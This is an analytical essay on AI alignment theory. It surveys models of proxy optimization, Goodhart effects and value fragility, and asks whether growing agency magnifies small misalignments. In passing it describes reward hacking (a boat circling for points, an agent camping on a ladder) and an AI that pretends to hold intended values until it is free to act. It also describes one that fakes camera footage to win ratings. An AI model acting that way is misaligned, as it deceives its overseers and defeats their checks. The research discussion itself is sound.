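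The first error is incompetence, the second is a malfunction, and the third results from a trade-off that the engineers chose, though the user may disagree with it. The newsletter error is the closest to misalignment. The filter learned to predict which messages people report, and it predicted correctly. A more accurate filter would make this error more consistently, just as a more capable boat-racing agent is more likely to find the trick.

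Even so, the wrong target in the newsletter case is attributable mainly to the developers, because the filter doesn't tend to cause more reports, for example by making newsletters more annoying. Fixing this error requires a different training target, whereas the other three need new data, a repair and a different cut-off. The 2% error rate doesn't show which of these fixes would help.

### Whether the verdict needs an agent

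The case for making agency a precondition is that "misaligned" then refers specifically to systems that work toward the wrong end, a problem that more skill would not fix. As Dung argues, good behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. The losing chess program is aligned despite playing badly, and a person who behaves well only under threat is not aligned. Preference Alignment, one of the narrower concepts that Jha and colleagues suggest, includes this precondition. It requires an aligned system to have preference-like states, and those preferences must be desirable. A spam filter has no such states, so there are no preferences to assess.

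It is hard to say how much agency a system needs before it can be called aligned or misaligned. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If alignment required that kind of agency, the agent that wiped PocketOS's data would be neither aligned nor misaligned, which is hard to accept. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) avoids the issue by attributing misaligned goals to AI systems "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all". Dennett's thin notion of a goal covers the PocketOS agent, but it also covers chess engines and, just barely, thermostats.

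Those who think behaviour is enough can reply that people can see what a system does but have to guess at its goals. People could tell that MCAS, the Boeing trim system, behaved unacceptably without a theory of agency. Some current definitions lean this way. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), recent ones from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR count unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. But the paper also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. "Misalignment" could then become an untestable explanation for any failure.

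On the third view, every system gets some verdict, and the verdict has more content as the system's agency grows. Dennett's thermostat is the best argument for this. At first, the verdict on it concerns only temperature. As it gains senses, knowledge and options, its goal can be right or wrong about more things, and no single addition turns it into an agent. The view explains why people hesitate over simple devices without requiring a threshold. It fits the four systems better than the other two views do, as long as we don't treat agency as a single scale. How much content a verdict has seems to depend mostly on how many kinds of behavior we can predict from a single hypothesis about the system's goal.

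An alignment score describes a weak agent's behaviour more completely than a strong agent's. If a thermostat kept the room comfortable for 98% of last winter, it will probably do so again next winter, and there isn't much else to know about it. Defenders of the precondition view can still object that a high score is uninformative when there is very little to score, but for behaviour this is mostly wrong.

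But a high score can also be easy to get. Let *a* be a system's score and *b* the score of a device that does nothing. Then (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieves. If 120 of the 200 messages are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through scores 60%, and the real filter's 98% represents 95% of the possible improvement. A smoke alarm that never sounds is right almost every minute but achieves none of the possible improvement. On Takeover Avoidance, a spam filter and a device that does nothing both score 100%, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The objection is therefore right about Takeover Avoidance but wrong about Task Reliability.

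Users need a word for unwanted outputs, whatever the cause, and this is the usual argument for "misaligned". For a spam filter, though, they already have "error" and "defect", which don't suggest a cause that isn't there. The argument is stronger for a chat model, because a user who receives an invented citation can't tell whether the model lacked the facts or had them and wrote something else. If asking the model to check each source is enough to produce the right citation, it could have given that citation the first time. "Misaligned" is then more useful to developers than "error", because it suggests that making the model more knowledgeable may not fix the problem.

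## The case that greater agency magnifies small misalignments

A spam filter with the wrong target makes its user miss a few newsletters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks a powerful enough system with the wrong target could cause the loss of almost everything of value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

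His main example is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. A mind with nearly every human value except this one might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know exactly which feelings people enjoy, but not that people want those feelings to be about something real. It would feel as if it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.

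Yudkowsky grants that some omissions would not be fatal, and claims only that more than one would be. One objection is that a mind this intelligent would notice its mistake. He replies that the missing values won't simply appear and override the goals the mind already has. Most maximizers would explore as long as exploring was useful, then keep repeating the best option they had found.

The essay relies on a long series of earlier posts and proves nothing by itself. It also does not specify how powerful a system has to be before a given omission becomes disastrous, which matters for judging systems that are far from all-powerful. Several mathematical models now address parts of the problem.

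### What happens to a value that the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person. The robot maximizes a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest.

The result depends on limited resources. Raising any attribute uses resources and lowering it frees them, and the robot can reach only those states of the world whose total resource use stays within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

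Under these assumptions, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet. The robot would do this even with no aversion to the missing attribute, because it has another use for the resources.

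Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. The proxy is based only on revenue and engagement.

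To illustrate with invented starting figures, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and no attribute can go below zero. As the system shifts toward revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement, is only 10 at that point, and the system can still raise it to 14.1 by pushing those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. The total is then also 14.1, lower than at the start. Pursuing the same proxy therefore first raises the total and then lowers it.

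Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving missing attributes to their minimum doesn't always leave people worse off. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the first condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level.

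The result also requires that the person never intervene after giving the robot a proxy. In another version of the model, the person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. If the robot could waste resources, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately, because it might give up a huge amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a trivial gain. But if the robot wastes nothing, and each new proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, then small enough steps are sure to make the person better off. In the content example, designers who checked often enough could stop near 20.

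"Small enough" depends on how much the robot changes the world between checks, so the robot's autonomy helps determine whether an incomplete proxy is safe. A recommender with this proxy could be fine if someone revises the proxy every week but harmful if nobody looks at it for two years.

### Separating the misfit from the power

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses separate quantities for how well an agent's values fit human values and how strongly the agent acts on them. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of closeness to human values, and then let it optimize the world. Humans give a state *x* the value *f*(*x*), and the agent gives it the value *g*(*x*).

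An optimizer starts from a probability distribution over states, which describes what would happen without the agent. It turns this into a new distribution, depending on *g* and on its optimizing power *k*. Cross and colleagues require four things of it:

- With *k* at zero, the distribution doesn't change.
- The expected value of *g* never falls as *k* increases.
- As *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states where *g* is close to its highest value.
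- The expected value of *g* approaches that highest value too. (If values have an upper and a lower limit, this condition and the previous one are equivalent.)

The definition covers any method, whether the agent plans, persuades people or tries millions of options. Optimizing power differs slightly from agency because it mostly combines how effective an agent is with how consistently it pursues its goal. The model represents the range of things the agent can affect separately, through the set of states. AlphaGo, for example, has enormous optimizing power over positions on a Go board but almost none over anything else.

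Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if optimizing it pushes expected human value to the lowest possible level as *k* grows, whatever the optimizer and starting distribution. They also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends up at or below some chosen level η.

In the simplest version of the model, the world has a finite number of states, *N*, and values run from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees that the agent and the humans disagree about at most a share β of the states. By Theorem 4.1, if humans regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic *g* can meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1/*N*. The smallest possible disagreement is one state, so only perfect agreement rules out catastrophe. The proof copies the human values and changes only the value of the worst state, to 1.

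### A railway junction

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. Turning a train delays it, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

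The agent is wrong about one setting in four, so β is 1/4, just enough for Theorem 4.1 to apply.

One kind of optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, shows how the damage depends on power. It multiplies the starting probability *p*(*x*) of each state by exp(*k*·*g*(*x*)), the number *e* raised to the power *k* times *g*(*x*), and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

*P*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)·exp(*k*·*g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*)·exp(*k*·*g*(*y*)), with the sum taken over all states *y*.

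If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the formula gives the following results. The "correct" agent's values are the same as the human ones.

| Optimizing power *k* | Chance of a crash, flawed agent | Expected human value, flawed agent | Expected human value, correct agent | Loss from the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
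| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The flawed agent has the same values in every row, so any measure of fit that looks only at values would give it the same score each time. At power 1 the flaw hardly matters, because the agent barely influences the trains. At power 50 a crash is almost certain. This is the multiplier view of agency in its clearest form, with the loss growing while the misfit stays fixed. (The numbers for *k* have no real-world unit, so nobody can look up whether a current model is nearer 1 or 50.)

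In the four-setting example, the agent is wrong about a quarter of the settings. In an invented rail yard with 1,000 settings, the error can be much smaller. Humans value 333 settings at 0.9, 333 at 0.7 and 333 at 0.4, and the last setting is a crash. The agent values 999 settings correctly but again gives the crash a 1, so by most standards it is much better aligned than the agent in the first example. With the same formula and an even start, expected human value rises from 0.67 at power 0 to 0.87 at power 10 and 0.88 at power 20, then falls to 0.62 at power 50 and 0.01 at power 100.

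So better agreement postpones the damage but also makes the early evidence misleading. Someone who watched this agent go from power 0 to power 20 would see steady improvement and might reasonably conclude that giving it more power was a good idea.

In the rail yard, reducing the share of wrong states a thousandfold only about doubles the power at which the crash becomes as likely as all the best settings combined. With 333 best settings and one crash, that power is about 58. With a thousand times as many settings of each good kind and still only one crash, it would be about 127. The power needed rises so little because Boltzmann weights grow exponentially with *k*, while the number of competing states stays fixed. Other optimizers could behave differently between the start and the limit.

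### Perfect states and thin spikes

Theorem 4.1 assumes that humans regard no state as perfect. Theorem 4.2 applies if they give some states a value of 1 and their values take at least three different levels. The threshold for β then rises to the number of perfect states plus one, divided by *N*, because a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If letting both trains go straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the agent would have to be wrong about two settings out of four. Cross and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since people who would be happy with many outcomes can tolerate more error.

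This is only limited reassurance, because "catastrophic" is defined strictly. Suppose the agent correctly assigns 1 to both trains going straight but also assigns 1 to the crash. A powerful Boltzmann optimizer that starts from a uniform distribution would cause a crash half the time. Yet this *g* doesn't count as catastrophic, because a different optimizer with the same values might always send both trains straight.

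The threshold also shrinks quickly as the world grows. A yard with ten switches has 1,024 configurations, and one with twenty has more than a million. A test that allowed even one disagreement in a million would be too loose for the twenty-switch yard if none of its configurations were perfect.

Theorem 5.1 concerns continuous worlds, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test is now more forgiving of small differences. It draws states from some sampling distribution and requires the probability that the agent's value differs from the human value by more than α to be less than β. For any human value function, however small α and β are, some catastrophic *g* passes the test.

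The proof starts with a copy of the human values and flattens the extremes by less than the tolerance. It then adds a thin upward spike to 1 at the worst state, and a downward spike elsewhere so that the values still use the whole range from 0 to 1. The spikes can always be thin enough that the sampling almost never lands on them, but a sufficiently powerful agent still ends up at the top of the upward one. Even a test that always checked the worst state would rule out only the very worst result, because the upward spike could be right next to that state.

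A thinner spike takes more power to find, since less probability is near it at the start. The theorem is about the limit, so a developer can't use it to work out how much power would be too much for a given test.

### Every attribute, but the wrong weights

A natural response to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to make the proxy complete. Yudkowsky's examples suggest the same remedy, since each of his imagined minds is missing something. Cross and colleagues therefore also study agents that care about every attribute humans care about, and want more of each, but trade them off at different rates than humans do.

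An agent like this moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If attributes can't grow without limit, then by Theorem 6.1 some agent of this kind will push human value down to η or below exactly when the frontier contains a state that humans value at η or less.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Depending on how the agent weights the two, its favourite outcome can still be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether, even though it always prefers more satisfaction to less.

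How much value is lost to a wrong weighting depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose that humans value a state at 2*a* + *b* and the agent values it at *a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are attributes that can't be negative. If resources limit *a* + *b* to 10, the agent puts everything into *b*, and humans get 10 when they could have had 20. If resources instead limit *a*² + *b*² to 100, the agent chooses a mixture of the two, and humans get 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. The same error in the weights loses half the possible value in the first case and a fifth in the second.

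Humans also can't end up below 10 in either case, however far off the agent's weights are, as long as it wants more of both attributes. A state with none of either would have the lowest conceivable value, 0, but it isn't on the frontier. Total catastrophe requires a possible state that is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes at once, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural. So a complete list of attributes gives some protection. Yudkowsky's claim looks strongest for missing values and rather weaker for mistaken weights, at least where the frontier curves and its worst point is tolerable.

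### Rewarding a step toward the goal

In those models, somebody constructs the bad proxy or omits something from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines the more ordinary mistake of rewarding an agent for progress toward a goal as if progress were valuable in itself.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of moving it to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there, it can either stay and keep receiving −1 per step or move to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state.

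With *M* at 1,000 and ε at 1%, an agent that always moves on earns about 9.8 per step on average, which is the best possible. Suppose the proxy is right about everything except the intermediate state, which it scores at 50 instead of −1. That error is modest compared with a reward of 1,000. But under the proxy, staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step, while always moving on earns only 10.3. The agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any behaviour can produce.

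An agent that tossed a coin to choose between moving and staying would average about 4.9, so the skilled agent does worse than the random one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, proves more general results of this kind, in which simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the proxy mixes in at least some fixed share, however small, of how promising each state is, provided that *M* is large enough and ε small enough for that share. For any slight error, some environment makes it severe, but the same error may have no effect in another. If ε were 10% in the example, always moving on would earn 87.5 per step by the same proxy, and the agent would behave as intended.

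An environment is sensitive to this error when it has some high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and others that are promising and easy to stay in but give a reward well below average. In a familiar case, a boat circled for points instead of finishing the race, because its score came from targets along the route. An agent trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward learned from human feedback, stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. It could collect that reward indefinitely, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

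Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI earns reward for each short success and loses the patient once they recover, it may get the most reward by arranging short successes for years.

### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass certain tests, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show training is at all likely to produce such values. They call the spiked *g* in their proof unnatural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophic values would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible *g*, which they don't specify in their model. Yudkowsky predicts a worthless future "with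 very high probability", which is a much stronger claim than these theorems support.

Suppose that the agent at the junction is wrong about exactly one of the four settings, that each setting is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A crash becomes the agent's favourite outcome only if the error falls on the crash setting and the value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. Theorem 4.1 applies throughout, but the typical loss is small. Averaged over all possible errors, an extremely powerful agent achieves a human value of about 0.83, compared with 0.90 for a perfectly aligned one.

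But random errors become more serious as the agent gets more options. Suppose the share of wrong settings stays at 1%, again with random values, and the best correct settings are worth 0.9. With 100 settings, there is one error, and it has a 10% chance of ranking above every correct setting. With 1,000 settings and ten errors, the chance that at least one error ranks that high is 65%. With 10,000 settings, it is over 99.99%. An agent that searches a large enough set of options for the highest score will almost certainly pick one it has misjudged, because overestimating an option raises its rank.

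This argument for magnification does not require a carefully placed spike, but its result is milder. Because the errors are random, the option the agent picks is about as good as one picked by lottery, and it is very rarely the worst. People lose the benefit of the optimization, and whether they lose more depends on how good a random option is. In a rail yard where nearly every setting is safe, a random option is tolerable. Yudkowsky expects a future that nobody steers by human values to be worthless, and if he is right, a random choice among possible futures would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

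The size of the errors matters as much as their number. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for a proxy score that equals the true value plus an error. If extreme errors are much rarer than extreme true values, a very high score is still good evidence of a very good outcome, and optimizing the proxy remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, a very high score is more likely to reflect a large error. Further optimization then becomes useless and eventually harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. So of two agents with the same average error, one could be safe to make more powerful and the other unsafe, and a single agreement rate wouldn't distinguish them.

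Training doesn't produce errors at random. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, and Cross and colleagues suggest that this preference could supply the missing probability distribution. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and the choice of language can make the probability of any particular *g* as large or as small as one likes. The suggestion therefore gives no number without further assumptions about what counts as simple in a real training process. Still, a thin spike at exactly the worst state looks hard to describe in most languages.

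Rewarding steps toward a goal is harder to dismiss this way. A standard method learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they judge only what happens within each clip. Marklund and colleagues consider people who also judge where each clip is heading, as anyone might. If the clips show single steps and there is unlimited data, the method learns how promising each state is and treats this as the reward. In the three-state example, the resulting agent always ends up at −1 per step once *M* is above a low threshold, about 1.01 when ε is 1%. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of the true reward and how promising the states are.

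Of these results, this comes closest to showing that normal training produces a dangerous proxy. But it proves severe misalignment only for the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their exact definition of the error is probably too restrictive for real settings. A company that noticed the therapist's odd behaviour would also correct it, although another intermediate goal might then cause the same problem.

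We may have to test models to learn how likely a bad proxy is. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats what developers can train on as a family of proxies, each capturing one aspect of the intended behaviour. It proposes holding some proxies back from training, then testing whether a model that succeeds on the others also succeeds on these. Good results would be evidence that a model's errors are few and ordinary. But testers sample cases from a distribution, while a powerful agent chooses whatever it ranks highest. In the yard with 1,000 settings, a hundred random checks would miss the one wrong setting nine times out of ten, but an agent with enough power would choose it.

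## The case that approximate alignment can be enough

Humans don't fully agree about what is valuable, so an AI can't be required to agree perfectly with human values. Grace uses this disagreement to argue for tolerating imperfect alignment. People would probably still disagree somewhat even after reflecting for as long as they liked, so human values fill a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, letting them determine the long-run future would seem no worse in expectation, from one person's point of view, than letting other people's values determine it.

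Even one person's values may fill a region, since the same person could reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Grace also describes a larger region of values whose holders behave acceptably because of incentives. Most of the time, particularly evil people don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Grace expects this larger region to shrink for more capable creatures, such as advanced AIs.

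To argue that AI will cause disaster, one has to show that the goals an AI ends up with are too far from the human-like goals its developers train for, not just that they differ. Nobody knows how far is too far. The limit may also vary by dimension, and Grace allows that on some dimensions any deviation could be catastrophic. Thorstad similarly says that some degree of misalignment would not be surprising, but that arguments that AI systems will disempower humanity depend on misalignment in a much stronger sense.

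Being no worse than a future shaped by other people is a modest standard, because a person might value that future far less than one shaped by their own values. Grace concedes this, but replies that anyone in that position should worry about more general problems than AI.

### Learned faces and missing noses

Grace thinks *d* could turn out to be very small. Training on a finite number of examples will leave some error, but more data reduces it. Humans also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so the variation among humans may come from a similar process and be about as large as this error. But if a system learns a quite different goal and pretends to have the intended one until it is free to act, its values could be almost anything, and *d* would probably be unacceptably large.

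Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile by imagining one component, such as boredom, deleted. Grace compares this with deleting the nose from a face. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so faces are fragile too, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that in 2009, when Yudkowsky made the argument, writing values down seemed closer to the plan, and that people kept the conclusion after machine learning changed the method.

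Grace also asks for a concrete example of a slight difference in values that is both likely to survive training and disastrous. Valuing satisfaction a little more relative to joy doesn't seem to qualify. The best candidate so far is probably one that Marklund and colleagues study, a small reward for progress toward a goal, because an ordinary training method can produce it.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

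Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which a robot drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, assumes the kind of error that Grace thinks training avoids. The theorem covers only proxies that ignore some attributes altogether. Neth calls these subset proxies and counts the restriction as a limitation of the model. A proxy could include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding up two attributes that deserve different weights. It could also measure something people don't care about, in the hope that this is correlated with something they do care about.

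A small world that Neth uses shows how much this matters. It has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources cap 2ˣ + 2ʸ at 20. Suppose that happiness matters twice as much as beauty, so the true value is 2*x* + *y*. The best state is then worth about 10.2. An agent that gives the two equal weight reaches a state worth 10.0, a loss of about 2%. An agent that cares only about happiness reaches 8.5, and one that cares only about beauty reaches 4.2.

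Neth does not side with the tolerant view, though, and mainly argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the wrong condition for a large loss. The condition rules out reasonable measures of value, as the last section noted, and it doesn't guarantee that optimizing the proxy makes the overall outcome worse. In the same world, with happiness and beauty equally important, an agent that maximizes only happiness ends with a total of 4.25. That is slightly better than the original total of 4 if both start at 2, but worse than the original 6 if both start at 3.

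Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that any reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When this condition holds, optimizing a subset proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For example, suppose a university department maximizes its publication count. Its papers currently have some significance, and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing it. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat balanced.

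Omitting a value is still dangerous. The theorem also applies to a proxy that merely correlates with what people care about, because such a proxy leaves out the thing itself. Grace's argument works only if training produces proxies that leave out nothing important, which is a claim about training rather than about the mathematics of optimization.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Even a proxy that reflects everything people care about will misjudge some options, and extreme errors do the most damage under strong optimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when these errors make further optimization useless. The errors in a proxy score are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, and light-tailed otherwise.

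One model of optimization keeps only the options whose score exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. If true value has no upper limit, and the errors in the score are independent of true value and have a light enough tail, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and their tail is much heavier than that of true value, the average eventually falls back to the average for all options.

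Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have the same mean and standard deviation. In one case they are normally distributed, and in the other they follow a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often.

| Options kept, by proxy score | Average true value, light-tailed errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
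|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.05 |

The two proxies have equally large errors by the usual measure. The heavy-tailed one is slightly better under mild selection but nearly useless under strong selection, because almost every top score then comes from a huge error.

Kwa and colleagues also study the usual way of training a language model on human feedback. A reward model scores each output by predicting how people would rate it. Developers penalize the trained model for drifting from the original, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. The penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the new model produces outputs that score above some high level *t* with probability *c*/*t*, and otherwise behaves as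 before. Its average score rises by about *c* or more. But as *t* increases, the drift shrinks toward zero, because outputs with such scores were not extremely rare in the original model. The new model could therefore have an excellent score and a tiny penalty, but no more true value than the old one.

Training won't necessarily find a model like this, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and drift would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. When they deliberately searched for high-scoring text, they found only modest scores, on text that was extremely improbable under the original model. Using the best of this text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, and other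 methods could have raised it far more with the same amount of drift.

This gives the tolerant view limited support. The reward models were small, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but only options of middling value have any errors. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling options, so stricter selection can't find the very good ones. Some dependence between errors and true value could also explain why heavy optimization of small reward models reduced true performance in an earlier experiment.

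El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the tail of the error decides whether too much optimization is merely useless or actually harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption of independence. When true value and error are both normally distributed, and true value varies more than the error does, they show that true value keeps rising with the score even if the two are correlated. For a very high score *m*, the average true value is about

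*m* · (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of true value, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance.

Light tails are not enough by themselves. True value must also vary more than the error. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives −*m*/4, so the highest-scoring options are the worst ones. Job applicants might fit this pattern if the least skilled exaggerated the most.

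Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. Optimizing the proxy then drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Whether an approximate proxy is good enough therefore depends on where its errors fall as well as how large they get.

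Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence as the penalty might help, because Rényi divergence penalizes a model more for making rare outputs much more likely. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the score can inflate. In their experiments, the proxy agreed better with the true reward under this penalty than under a KL penalty. Their guarantees cover tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−*x*^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not power laws such as the one in the table.

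### Conduct as good as a well-behaved person's

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, defends tolerating approximate alignment on the basis of an agent's conduct instead of its values. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone who interacts with it or is affected by it. Minai models the idea on bounded rationality and argues that people should expect no more of generally intelligent machines than they do of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

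Minai argues that useful agents can't be perfectly safe. A robot waiter, for example, has to handle situations that nobody planned for, which takes autonomy, creativity and the ability to set its own subgoals. Those abilities also allow an agent to deceive, disobey and do harm. Minai sees a trade-off between the attributes that make an agent perform well and those that make it safe, such as obedience and honesty. To get a durable compromise, Minai would design agents to be more like animals and teach them values in stages from the beginning, as children learn them, instead of correcting a finished model.

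If Minai is right, perfect alignment can't be achieved. But bounded alignment isn't necessarily enough, because the best attainable agent might still be too dangerous to build.

The comparison with people works best for an agent that has about as much power as a person. Suppose one in a million of an agent's consequential decisions is unacceptable. A person who makes 100 consequential decisions a day would make an unacceptable one about every 27 years. A model that makes a billion a day across all its copies would make 1,000 unacceptable ones daily. Scale also affects what "almost everyone" means. If a system affects all eight billion people, a standard of 99.9% leaves out eight million. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Minai's definition leaves the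 last two questions open.

People also tolerate imperfect neighbours and dogs partly because they can restrain them. An owner can leash a dog that bites, and a violent person faces many others of similar strength. Grace's larger region of values depends on the same kind of restraint. An agent far more powerful than any person could behave well for years and then do something nobody can stop or reverse. The comparison might still hold if there were other agents of similar power around it, though copies of one model would share its faults and might fail together.

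Minai concedes that humans may be no more able to constrain the attitudes of much more intelligent agents than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. Minai also expects agents to keep learning after release, so the effects of good training may not last, and thinks kill switches would be futile. Bounded alignment is a sensible goal for a robot waiter whose employer can return it, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that can outthink everyone unless there is some way to correct its failures.

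### Two kinds of small difference

"Almost always acceptable" limits how often an agent fails but not how badly. Grace's *d* is similarly ambiguous, and the main reply to Grace depends on that ambiguity.

Suppose that an AI's valuation of every possible state is within ε of the human one. Then the AI's favourite state is at most 2ε worse for humans than their own favourite. Humans value the AI's favourite at most ε less than the AI does. The AI values it at least as highly as the humans' favourite, which it values at most ε less than humans do. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, humans lose at most 0.02, however powerful the AI is. For differences of this kind, Grace is right, and more agency can't turn a small misalignment into a disaster.

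The reply is that training is likely to leave a different kind of error, in which the AI's values are nearly perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others. Imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and learns from people who rate camera footage of the plant. They would rate convincing fake footage of a safe plant as highly as real footage, so the AI may learn to value convincing footage rather than safety. The two goals lead to the same actions while faking the footage is too difficult, but they can lead to very different actions once the AI is able to do it.

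More data of the same sort wouldn't reduce this error, because a safe plant and a good fake get the same ratings. The error also differs from human disagreement, because people with quite different values would nearly all object to the fake if they knew about it. An AI that preferred the fake would therefore be outside Grace's region, even if it agreed with humans in 99.99% of situations. The thin spikes that Cross and colleagues use in a proof are also errors of this kind.

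Image generators' success at learning faces is weak evidence about this second kind of error, because they produce faces like those in their training data. A closer analogy for a powerful agent is a program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest, and such searches tend to find images that don't look like faces at all. A system that mostly imitates good conduct, like Grace's weak pseudo-agents, may stay close enough to its examples for the comparison with faces to hold. But when people want something nobody has achieved, the system has no examples to imitate and has to search. Grace's argument therefore becomes less reassuring as agents rely more on search.

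### When closer is worse

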